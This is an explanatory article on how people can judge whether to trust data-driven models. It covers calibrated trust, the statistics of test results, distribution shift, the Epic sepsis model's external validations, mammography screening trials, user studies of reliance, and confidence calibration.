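# How People Can Decide Whether to Trust a Data-Driven Model

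## What it means to decide whether to trust a model

A data-driven model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include credit-scoring models, software that looks for tumours in scans, and the large language models behind chatbots. A learning procedure fits a formula to patterns in a set of examples, and the formula then produces answers for new cases. Most of the answers may be right, but some will be wrong, often with no outward sign. In many models, the formula has so many parts that nobody can follow it from input to output. Anyone who receives an answer from a model has to decide whether to act on it.

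Psychologists and engineers who studied autopilots and factory controllers developed most of the vocabulary for discussing trust in machines in the 1980s and 1990s, and machine learning researchers later borrowed it. Many more people now have to decide whether to trust a model. Rainie and Anderson (2026) reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, and that 39% of users thought they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers. A poll cannot show whether those users are right, because the quality of the models' answers partly determines how much dependence is too much, and users may not know how good the answers are.

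### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude in which a person expects a model to do what they need in an uncertain situation. This definition follows *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems. The outcome must be uncertain and the person must have something to lose, so someone who already knows the answer, or who would not mind a mistake, is not trusting the model. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) concludes from this that an experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's merits.

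*Trustworthiness* is the model's actual capacity to do what people trust it to do, whatever anyone believes about it. It makes sense only relative to a stated task and standard, which Jacovi and Miller call a contract. *Reliance* is acting on the model's output. A rival definition of trust, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 for trust within organisations, is a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to action. Lee and See keep attitude and action separate because many other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may trust their own manual control more.

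People often rely on AI tools they do not trust. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports Census Bureau data from June 2025 in which 35.1% of US adults said their household had used AI to find information. Of the adults who reported any household use of AI, only 13.8% trusted the information they got from it, though some were judging a tool that a relative had used. Programmers show a similar split. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) summarises the 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow, in which 84% used or planned to use AI tools, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. This can be reasonable, because a programmer can test code before using it, and a doubtful source is still worth consulting when its answers are easy to check.

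Trust without good reason is harder to notice in oneself. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. This user will often be right, because well-funded projects tend to have both polished interfaces and accurate models. But if somebody secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much. Jacovi and Miller therefore define trust as warranted only if a change in the model's trustworthiness could change that trust. By this definition, a person can have unwarranted trust in an excellent model and never be harmed by it. The definition also provides a test, at least in principle, in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again.

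Designers can produce unwarranted trust on purpose. Chau, Endert and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Fostering Trust in ML*, report on a 2022 seminar where one group coined the term "trust junk" for design choices that aim to raise trust but have no specific connection to the data, the model or the decision. The group also discussed a notice telling users that five other people in the organisation have accepted a recommendation today. Such a notice may raise trust, but it may equally pressure users to agree.

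Trust can also be second-hand. Most drivers trust a car because an engineer certified it, and could not judge the mechanics themselves. Chau and colleagues call this relationship-based trust, in contrast to evidence-based trust, which rests on evidence such as error rates. By Jacovi and Miller's test, the driver's trust can be warranted, provided that the engineer would have rejected a bad car.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

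Lee and See open their review with accidents in which people relied too much on automation. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite error and rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers make false alarms more likely when they tune a detector without considering how rare the danger is. For a model that gives advice, the corresponding errors are *over-reliance*, accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance*, rejecting right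 advice.

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the model's trustworthiness. It differs from calibrated *confidence*, which is a property of the probabilities a model outputs. Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability hardly changes the person's trust. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment instead of to the system as a whole.

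An invented example shows why an overall match between trust and quality is not enough. Suppose a clinic is choosing software that classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as "suspicious" or "harmless" and gives a confidence figure. One candidate is right about 90 lesions out of 100, and three doctors try it on the same 100. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other. Dr Avery accepts every answer. Dr Blake reasons that a model with 90% accuracy deserves 90% acceptance, and rejects ten answers at random. Dr Cole also rejects ten, but seven of them are among the model's ten mistakes.

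| Doctor in the invented clinic | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery, who accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Blake, who rejects ten at random | 9 on average | 9 on average | 82 on average |
| Cole, who rejects ten with some discernment | 3 | 3 | 94 |

Blake accepts the model's answers at a rate that exactly matches its accuracy, but does worse than someone who accepts every answer. Cole accepts just as many answers as Blake and does better than the model. The difference is *appropriate reliance*, which means being able to tell right advice from wrong, following the first and rejecting the second. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that when every decision carries high stakes, people have to adjust their trust case by case. To do that,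 they need some knowledge of where the model makes errors, which its average accuracy does not provide.

A campaign to raise trust in the clinic would make both Blake and Cole act like Avery. Blake would then make eight more correct decisions, but Cole would make four fewer. Lee and See accordingly advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Much of the research on explaining AI has nonetheless aimed at greater trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, found that many studies assume explanations will increase trust, although experiments have given mixed results. The assumption is strange, because an explanation that exposes a fault ought to lower trust. Visser and colleagues prefer to treat distrust as a separate dimension, so that a person can trust a model a good deal and still watch it closely, as Cole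 does. They admit that this view has had little empirical testing.

### A decision of trust

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about model design in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of models that their builders constrain so that people can follow how they reach their predictions. Its second principle is that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". They could just as well enable distrust, although advocates often recommend them on the ground that they create trust. On this view, a doctor who reads a scoring rule, finds something medically absurd in it and rejects the model has had the full benefit of interpretability. Rudin and colleagues argue that the same doctor would have to decide on much less information if the model were opaque.

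The survey does not address how the doctor should make the decision. Its ten challenges are technical, and range from finding the best small decision tree to making models interpretable when they learn by trial and error. Rudin and colleagues write that challenges of human-computer interaction "can be saved for another day". They also set aside the social difficulties of putting a model into use, though they acknowledge that these can be much harder than the technical ones.

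To decide whether to trust a readable model, a person needs a standard to judge it against. Jacovi and Miller say that seeing how a model works leads to trust only if the person understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what they already consider good reasoning. A patient could follow every branch of a ten-line decision tree for assessing moles and still not know whether a dermatologist would find it sensible.

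Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if trust were only confidence in good performance, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. Lipton also suggests a sense of trust that is more useful in the clinic, where trusting a model may mean feeling comfortable handing control to it. It then matters which cases the model gets right as well as how many. If the model makes mistakes only where people also make them, handing over control doesn't increase the expected errors. If it fails on lesions that any dermatologist would get right, there may always be a reason to keep a dermatologist supervising it.

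### Three decisions, and the people who make them

The invented clinic has to decide whether to adopt a classifier. Its doctors then have to decide whether to accept each prediction, and someone later has to judge whether the clinic should keep using the software. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a model from trusting a prediction, and the evidence for the two differs.

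To decide whether to adopt the classifier, a clinic needs evidence about its performance across many patients, including how often it errs on lesions like the clinic's own, whether it misses melanomas or raises false alarms about harmless moles, and how the doctors would have done without it. This evidence helps little with an individual patient. The doctor knows that about ten answers in a hundred are wrong and needs to know whether this is one of them, so the useful evidence has to differ from case to case. Tomsett and colleagues imagine a radiologist who has two kinds of case-specific evidence. An explanation of the output lets the radiologist compare the basis for it with medical knowledge. An estimate of the model's uncertainty can point to gaps in its training, which are inevitable when hospitals with different patients use the same model.

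Over time, a new camera or a different mix of patients can make the data the classifier receives differ from the data the developer tested it on. This is *distribution shift*, and last year's test figures will not show it because they were calculated from the earlier data.

People change as well. Lee and See describe experiments in which operators with several tasks at once failed to catch the faults of highly reliable automation. Researchers found the same when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. In one flight simulation, participants became substantially better at detecting failures after doing the monitoring by hand for ten minutes. People also trust and use automation less if it was unreliable at first, even after it improves, perhaps because those who avoid a system never find out that it has got better. These findings are a reason for the clinic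 to keep a record of outcomes, such as biopsy results, rather than rely on its doctors' feel for the software.

The evidence a person needs also depends on what that person stands to lose. In Jacovi and Miller's example of a credit-scoring model, the loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults. The applicant risks being refused a loan he or she deserved, or being charged a higher interest rate on it, so a score that serves the officer well could still fail the applicant.

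The differences are at least as large in the clinic. The developer can open, retrain and test the model. A dermatologist is an expert user who can check the output against their own trained judgment. Someone who uses a phone version on a mole at home is a lay user and can't check it that way. The person affected is the patient whose biopsy depends on the result. That patient may never see the output, and their trust in the model is mostly trust in the doctor. A regulator sees test results and paperwork but no patients. Jacovi and Miller note that experts can vouch for a model without running any risk from it themselves. Deciding whether to believe them then means judging the experts.

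All of them depend on evidence that reaches them in a particular form, or *modality*. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and a careful buyer might well consider these in roughly that order. The clinic would start with the model's test results and track record, then look at the confidence figures that come with individual predictions. Next it would look at how the model works. Some models are simple enough to read, and for opaque ones separate methods compute explanations after the fact. Language models also produce written reasoning, and researchers can examine the activity inside them. The clinic's staff could then question the model and check its answers, before turning to the developer's documentation, the limits the developer discloses and the reports of outside auditors.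 Only a test of the doctors can establish whether, with all this evidence, they trust the right predictions, as Cole did.

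## Test results and track record

The invented clinic starts with the record of how often the classifier has been right. A record is evidence about one particular job, so the clinic first has to write down what the job is. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives a trust contract three parts. The first is a distribution of data, meaning the kind of cases the model will meet. The second is a set of tasks, each of which measures something about the model's behaviour on those cases. The third is a success rule, which returns 1 if the measurements are good enough and 0 if they are not. Shen then scores a model by the probability

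*P*( *S*(*f*, *T*, *D*) = 1 | *B* ),

where *f* is the model, *D* the data, *T* the tasks, *S* the success rule and *B* the available evidence. The items in *B* are *behaviour certificates*, Shen's name for a piece of evidence paired with a conclusion about how the model behaves. The probability is partly subjective. It can rise or fall as evidence arrives while the model itself stays the same, and two careful people who have seen different evidence can disagree about it.

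The clinic's contract might cover photographs that its staff take of lesions its patients are worried about. The model succeeds if it flags at least 90% of the melanomas and at most 20% of the harmless lesions. The contract doesn't require the software to be fast, to protect patients' privacy or to work equally well on dark and light skin.

The clinic can measure the model's success by running it on cases from the contract's distribution, if it can collect plenty of them. Shen calls this *estimation*. Often it isn't possible, because the cases don't exist yet or nobody has defined the task precisely. The clinic must then reason from other evidence, such as the model's results at another hospital or the way its developer trained it, which Shen calls *inference*. Shen advises people to prefer estimation when they have the choice. This advice is part of a larger argument that people can judge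 a model by running it, without seeing inside it.

Shen also proposes grading certificates from 1 to 5 on correctness, relevance to the contract and understandability. A mathematical proof about a model may score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance. Test results are often more relevant but less correct, because people draw too wide a conclusion from them. For example, developers of early medical models tested them on patients from one hospital and concluded that the models would work at another, though the evidence only supported a claim about the first hospital.

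### What 200 lesions can show

Suppose the clinic tests the model on 200 of its old photographs that have biopsy results. Forty show melanomas and 160 show harmless lesions. The model flags 34 of the melanomas, so its *sensitivity* is 85%. It clears 144 of the harmless lesions, so its *specificity* is 90%.

The model's sensitivity of 85% is below the 90% in the contract, but 40 melanomas are too few to show whether its true sensitivity falls short. A 95% Wilson interval contains every true sensitivity *p* for which the observed 85% lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40). The interval runs from about 71% to 93%, so the model may miss more than a quarter of melanomas, or it may meet the contract. The false alarm rate is 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 16%, entirely below the permitted 20%.

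The clinic would need about 200 melanomas to narrow the first interval to about five points either side. If 2% of the lesions it sees are melanomas, it would have to photograph 10,000 lesions. Testers usually avoid the wait by gathering a set in which the disease is much more common than in real life, as the clinic did. This need not change sensitivity or specificity, but it raises the share of flagged cases that have the disease.

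| Invented figures | Melanomas flagged | Harmless lesions flagged | Share of flags that are melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of 200 lesions, 20% of them melanomas | 34 of 40 | 16 of 160 | 68% |
| 1,000 everyday lesions, 2% of them melanomas | 17 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 15% |

A doctor who remembers from the test that two flags in three were right will be badly wrong about the next patient. The same problem arises in breast screening. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the literature in which a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. When asked for this figure, many physicians give the sensitivity, 80%, instead. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because a program that called every lesion harmless would be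 right about 98% of everyday lesions, while the clinic's classifier would be right about 90%.

A model that makes no mistakes in 100 cases could still have an error rate of about 3%. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. This is an example of what statisticians call the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error. Anyone who needs fewer than one error in a thousand therefore has to see about 3,000 cases without one.

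### How a good score misleads

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, an assumption that fails under distribution shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) gives an example. Google's mammography software did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. It found 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the images, with slightly more false alarms. Researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold, the score above which the software flags an image. A silent trial like this is a good way to detect a shift before it hurts anyone. Afterwards, the clinic could track how many lesions the model flags.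 It should expect about 115 in every 1,000. If the number jumped to 200, the clinic would know, well before the biopsy results came back, that something had changed. A steady number would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

A model can also get the right answers by using a *shortcut*, a pattern that accompanies the correct answer in the data but has nothing to do with it in the world. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) mentions a skin cancer model that had picked up on surgical ink. Doctors often draw on a lesion they plan to remove, so ink is a fair sign that a doctor was already worried. Such a model will score well on any test set where doctors marked lesions this way, including one from the clinic's own archive. More photographs of the same sort will not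 expose the fault, so the clinic would have to break the link between ink and cancer on purpose, for example by photographing harmless moles before and after drawing on them.

Easy cases inflate scores too. Suppose that 100 of the clinic's 160 harmless lesions were ones any doctor would dismiss at a glance, and that the model cleared them all. That leaves 60 harder lesions, of which it cleared 44, or 73%. This figure is more useful to the doctors because these are the lesions they want help with. The only drawback of reporting easy and hard cases separately is that the samples are smaller and the intervals wider.

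The last common fault is *leakage*, when test questions or their answers get into the training data. With photographs, this can happen if one picture of a mole is used for training and another picture of the same mole is used for testing. Language models train on much of the public internet, so any published test may leak. Test makers respond by keeping questions secret. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions for language models, has some public questions, but most are hidden so that models cannot memorise the answers, according to Texas A&M (2026). However, outsiders cannot check the hidden questions for mistakes.

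### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. With that many cases, sampling error does not explain the weak predictive power that the research suggested.

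*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's area under the curve, or AUC, was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. About one alert in eight was correct. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in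 time.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not very meaningful clinically. In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Singh, who headed a machine learning committee at Michigan's health system, said the developers had built a model to predict sepsis as and when clinicians recognised it, although clinicians are known to miss sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so a warning was probably no longer of much use in some of the cases that raised the model's score. Epic's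 figure may have been a fair estimate of how well the model did a task that hospitals didn't need.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same model's AUC ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good) in external validations at other hospitals.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the developer's reported figures of 0.83 to 0.86 held up. The new version also beat the old one at every site. But when the researchers set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts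 were correct. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases.

The site comparison also shows the effect of base rates in real data. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But a smaller share of its alerts was correct at MetroHealth (20%, compared with 26% in Oregon), because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

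A model's test results depend on how they are counted, even when the model, the patients and the definition stay the same. Wong, Currey and colleagues first counted each patient's stay once, which gave an AUC of 0.82 in Michigan. But the software issues a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees a high score wants to know about the next few hours. When the researchers counted every score and looked four hours ahead, the AUC fell to 0.75 and the share of correct alerts fell from 13% to 2%. They also followed Epic's advice to leave out scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

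### Where the score does not reach

Broderick and colleagues divide the path from a real-world aim to a working model into four steps, and trust can fail at each. Analysts first replace the aim with a goal they can pursue with the data they have, then turn that goal into a mathematical problem, choose an algorithm to solve it, and write code to run the algorithm. A bad algorithm or a bug in the code will usually lower a test score, so the score is a partial check on the last two steps. It is a poor check on the first two, because the tester normally uses the same kind of data and the same measure of success as the developer, and so repeats any mistake the developer made in choosing them.

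Epic's model went wrong in the first two steps. It used billing codes as a proxy for sepsis, and its data came from hospitals that differed from the new ones. The clinic's own 89% accuracy in the 200-lesion test also has a fault in the second step, since it counts the six missed melanomas and the 16 false alarms as equally bad. Broderick and colleagues point out that analysts often count errors this way for convenience, even though the consequences are unequal and hard to quantify. They also find that research on trust concentrates on whether algorithms solve the stated mathematical problem, probably because that question has a fairly objective answer. Cross-validation, a standard method in which analysts repeatedly set aside part of their data for testing, doesn't show whether a model will work elsewhere, because it assumes that new data will come from the same source as the old.

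The test score may also fail to reveal faults in the code if the same faulty program prepares both the training and test data. Broderick and colleagues recall that NASA's instruments could detect the thinning of the ozone layer through much of the 1970s and 1980s, but that a side effect of the agency's data processing hid it.

Gelman, one of the paper's authors, helped *The Economist* build a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election. The model called 48 of 50 states correctly, but Biden did worse than it predicted in almost every state because the polls were off by about 2.5 percentage points in the same direction. A reader who only counted correct calls would have missed this error, which could have led the model to predict the wrong winner in a closer election. The team had found other faults by less formal means. They simulated polls from known opinions to check whether the model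 could recover those opinions, looked for forecasts that made no political sense, and published their code, in which outside readers found bugs.

### A randomised trial

Most tests compare a model's answers with the truth, but the clinic's patients are affected by what the doctors do after seeing those answers. A randomised trial can measure that effect directly. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of such a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

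Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers (interval 76.4% to 84.2%), compared with 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%), a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain held across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to the tissue where they began. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

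To calculate sensitivity, the researchers needed to know which cancers screening had missed, so they counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. An ordinary track record often lacks missed cases. If the invented clinic biopsies only suspicious-looking lesions, it will learn about false alarms within weeks, but a melanoma that both the model and the doctor dismissed may turn up a year later at another hospital or never appear in the clinic's records.

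There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 against 93 in groups of this size. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It did so narrowly, since the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0), and only a little came from missing fewer. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the European panel considers this unlikely to explain the result, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

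This is much stronger evidence than a test on stored images, but it comes from one combination of software, radiologists and patients. The trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. An upgrade may well be an improvement, but a hospital that installs it has to infer how well it will work from a trial of the older version.

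### Consistency in language models

A classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same photograph. Shen argues that every model is deterministic in this sense if the random numbers it uses count as part of its input. Chatbot users do not control those random numbers and rarely phrase a question the same way twice, so their contract should specify how reliable the answers must be over repeated attempts.

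*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around this problem, with 544 prompts that are easy for people. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the Google researchers gave them to 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The weakest model's score for being right at least sometimes was about 80 points higher than its score for being right every time.

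Part of such a drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who delegates a job with many steps. The best five models got at least one answer right in every family, so they were capable of the tasks they sometimes failed.

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so the scores do not estimate how often the models go wrong in ordinary use. The pattern of errors is more useful to an individual user. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. A user who knows this can check a model's answers about pictures more carefully than its answers about text. The researchers have released only about a fifth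 of the prompts, which gives some protection against leakage.

### What people do with accuracy figures

A reliable accuracy figure is useful only if it improves people's decisions. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) recruited online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction alone, saw the model's, and could then revise their own. In the first experiment, with 1,994 participants, some were told nothing about the model's accuracy and others were told that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. All saw the same model predictions. After 20 cases they learned their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%, and then did 20 more.

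People who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the other participants. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often participants switched before the feedback and about 1.4% afterwards, which was still a significant effect. A bonus of up to four dollars for correct answers made no difference, though Yin and colleagues warn that a doctor facing a life-or-death decision might behave differently.

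It can be reasonable to keep giving weight to a model's advertised accuracy after seeing the model at work. Getting 16 out of 20 answers right is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so a result from a large earlier test still deserves some weight, provided the new cases are similar. In a second experiment, some participants saw the model get only 11 of 20 right, which is hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy. After seeing this, those who had been told 90% followed the model no more than those who had been told 60%. A third experiment varied the observed accuracy while keeping the later predictions identical, and people followed the model more when they had seen it perform better. Overall, participants adjusted sensibly, although an exploratory analysis suggests they used a cruder method, mainly comparing the model's score with their own.

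None of this shows that participants followed the right predictions. An accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it cannot help anyone pick out the mistakes the way Dr Cole did.

People also respond to the pattern of a model's errors. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people in Britain diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two models. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. The skewed model scored 95% on its own training data and 73% on the test set, while the balanced one scored about 82% on both. Participants did not see these scores. They saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so the two appeared equally accurate.

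When participants were wrong at first and the balanced model was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average, compared with 12% for the skewed model. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the skewed one. Many stopped following the skewed model even when it was right, apparently because they had noticed that it kept suggesting dengue. But it still influenced them, and over the session they chose dengue more often even before seeing its advice.

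The participants had read that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that people took this into account, because they initially chose dengue less often than a cold. But they still chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold, by the study's estimate, which is far too often for a disease with six cases. The sample was small and half the advice was deliberately wrong, so the exact percentages may not apply to better tools.

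Outside the laboratory, most people never see a model's test results and have to judge it by what they remember of its performance. For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. Most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten. They were probably about correct, since one of its developers said in 2016 that it was around 90% accurate on good photographs. Experienced birdwatchers also knew when it was likely to fail, and doubted it when it named a species that was rare in the area or when the bird was one of the small brown ones that human experts confuse. One participant recognised a distribution shift without running a test. Asked whether they would use Merlin to help a vet identify a sick bird, they objected that its developers had probably not trained it on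 sick birds.

Beginners had no such resources. One said the app had been perfect so far, but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." Another assumed that an app with so many users must be accurate. Their impression of the app was as favourable as the experts', and would probably have stayed so if the app had got worse. Kim and colleagues spoke only to active users, so their sample excluded anyone who had stopped using the app because of its mistakes.

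## Signals of how sure the model is

The invented clinic's classifier was right about 178 of the 200 test lesions, or 89%, but that average is the same for every patient. Most classifiers also attach a confidence figure to each answer, such as "harmless, 97%". This figure requires no extra work and changes from case to case, so it is the natural place to look for a warning, if a low figure does go with a higher risk of error.

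### Calibrated confidence

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds for every other confidence level. In symbols, *P*(right | confidence = *c*) = *c*. A single answer can't confirm or refute this, since even a calibrated model gets about one in five of its 80%-confidence answers wrong. Testers therefore group many answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers.

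| Confidence in the invented test | Lesions | Average confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 60% | 12 (60%) |
| 70% to 90% | 40 | 80% | 28 (70%) |
| 90% to 100% | 140 | 98% | 138 (98.6%) |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ |,

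where *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in bin *b* and *N* is the total. For the clinic it comes to about 2.4 percentage points. This low average conceals the middle row, where the model is overconfident by ten points. Even that is uncertain, because with only 40 lesions the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 55% to 82%. The clinic would do better to ask the developer for the whole table, with the counts. It should also ask which patients the table came from, since a model calibrated where one lesion in five is a melanoma will generally not be calibrated where one in fifty is.

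Neural networks usually turn their internal scores into percentages with a formula called softmax, which makes the figures for all the possible labels add up to 100%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that nothing in this step forces the percentages to match how often the model is right. Developers can correct them afterwards, using cases they kept out of training. One common correction, Platt scaling, fits two numbers *w* and *b* and replaces each confidence *c* with a new figure *c*′ such that

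log( *c*′ / (1 − *c*′) ) = *w* × log( *c* / (1 − *c*) ) + *b*.

If *w* is one half and *b* is zero, a confidence of 98% (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 87.5% (odds of 7 to 1).

A calibrated figure is useful even to a doctor who never overrules the model's label. Suppose the clinic considers a missed melanoma 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If the probability of melanoma is *p*, a biopsy is worthwhile when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is greater than 1/21 (about 5%). If the model answers "harmless, 90%", the chance of melanoma is 10%, so a biopsy is worthwhile.

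Calibration alone doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. A program that gave all 200 answers a confidence of 89% would have a calibration error of zero, but its figures would be useless for choosing which answers to doubt. Researchers use the AUC, as for the sepsis model, to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the clinic's table it is about 0.85, if ties within a bin count as half. Of the 22 mistakes, 20 are among the 60 answers with less than 90% confidence, so a doctor who rechecked those 60 would see nearly all the mistakes. The other two had very high confidence, and the doctor would have to recheck another 140 lesions to find them. Platt scaling with a positive *w* wouldn't help, because it changes the confidence figures but not the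 order in which they rank the answers.

### Prediction sets

When there are many possible labels, a model can express uncertainty by giving more than one answer. *Conformal prediction* is a method for deciding how many answers to give. Suppose a product assigns a probability to each of ten skin conditions, and a clinic wants the product's list of answers to include the true condition for 90% of patients.

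The clinic first chooses a *score* for how badly a label fits a photograph. The simplest is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the label. The clinic then takes a *calibration set* of 99 photographs that the developer did not use for training and whose true diagnoses it knows. For each photograph, it calculates the score of the true diagnosis. If the true diagnosis was psoriasis and the model gave psoriasis a probability of 70%, the score is 0.30.

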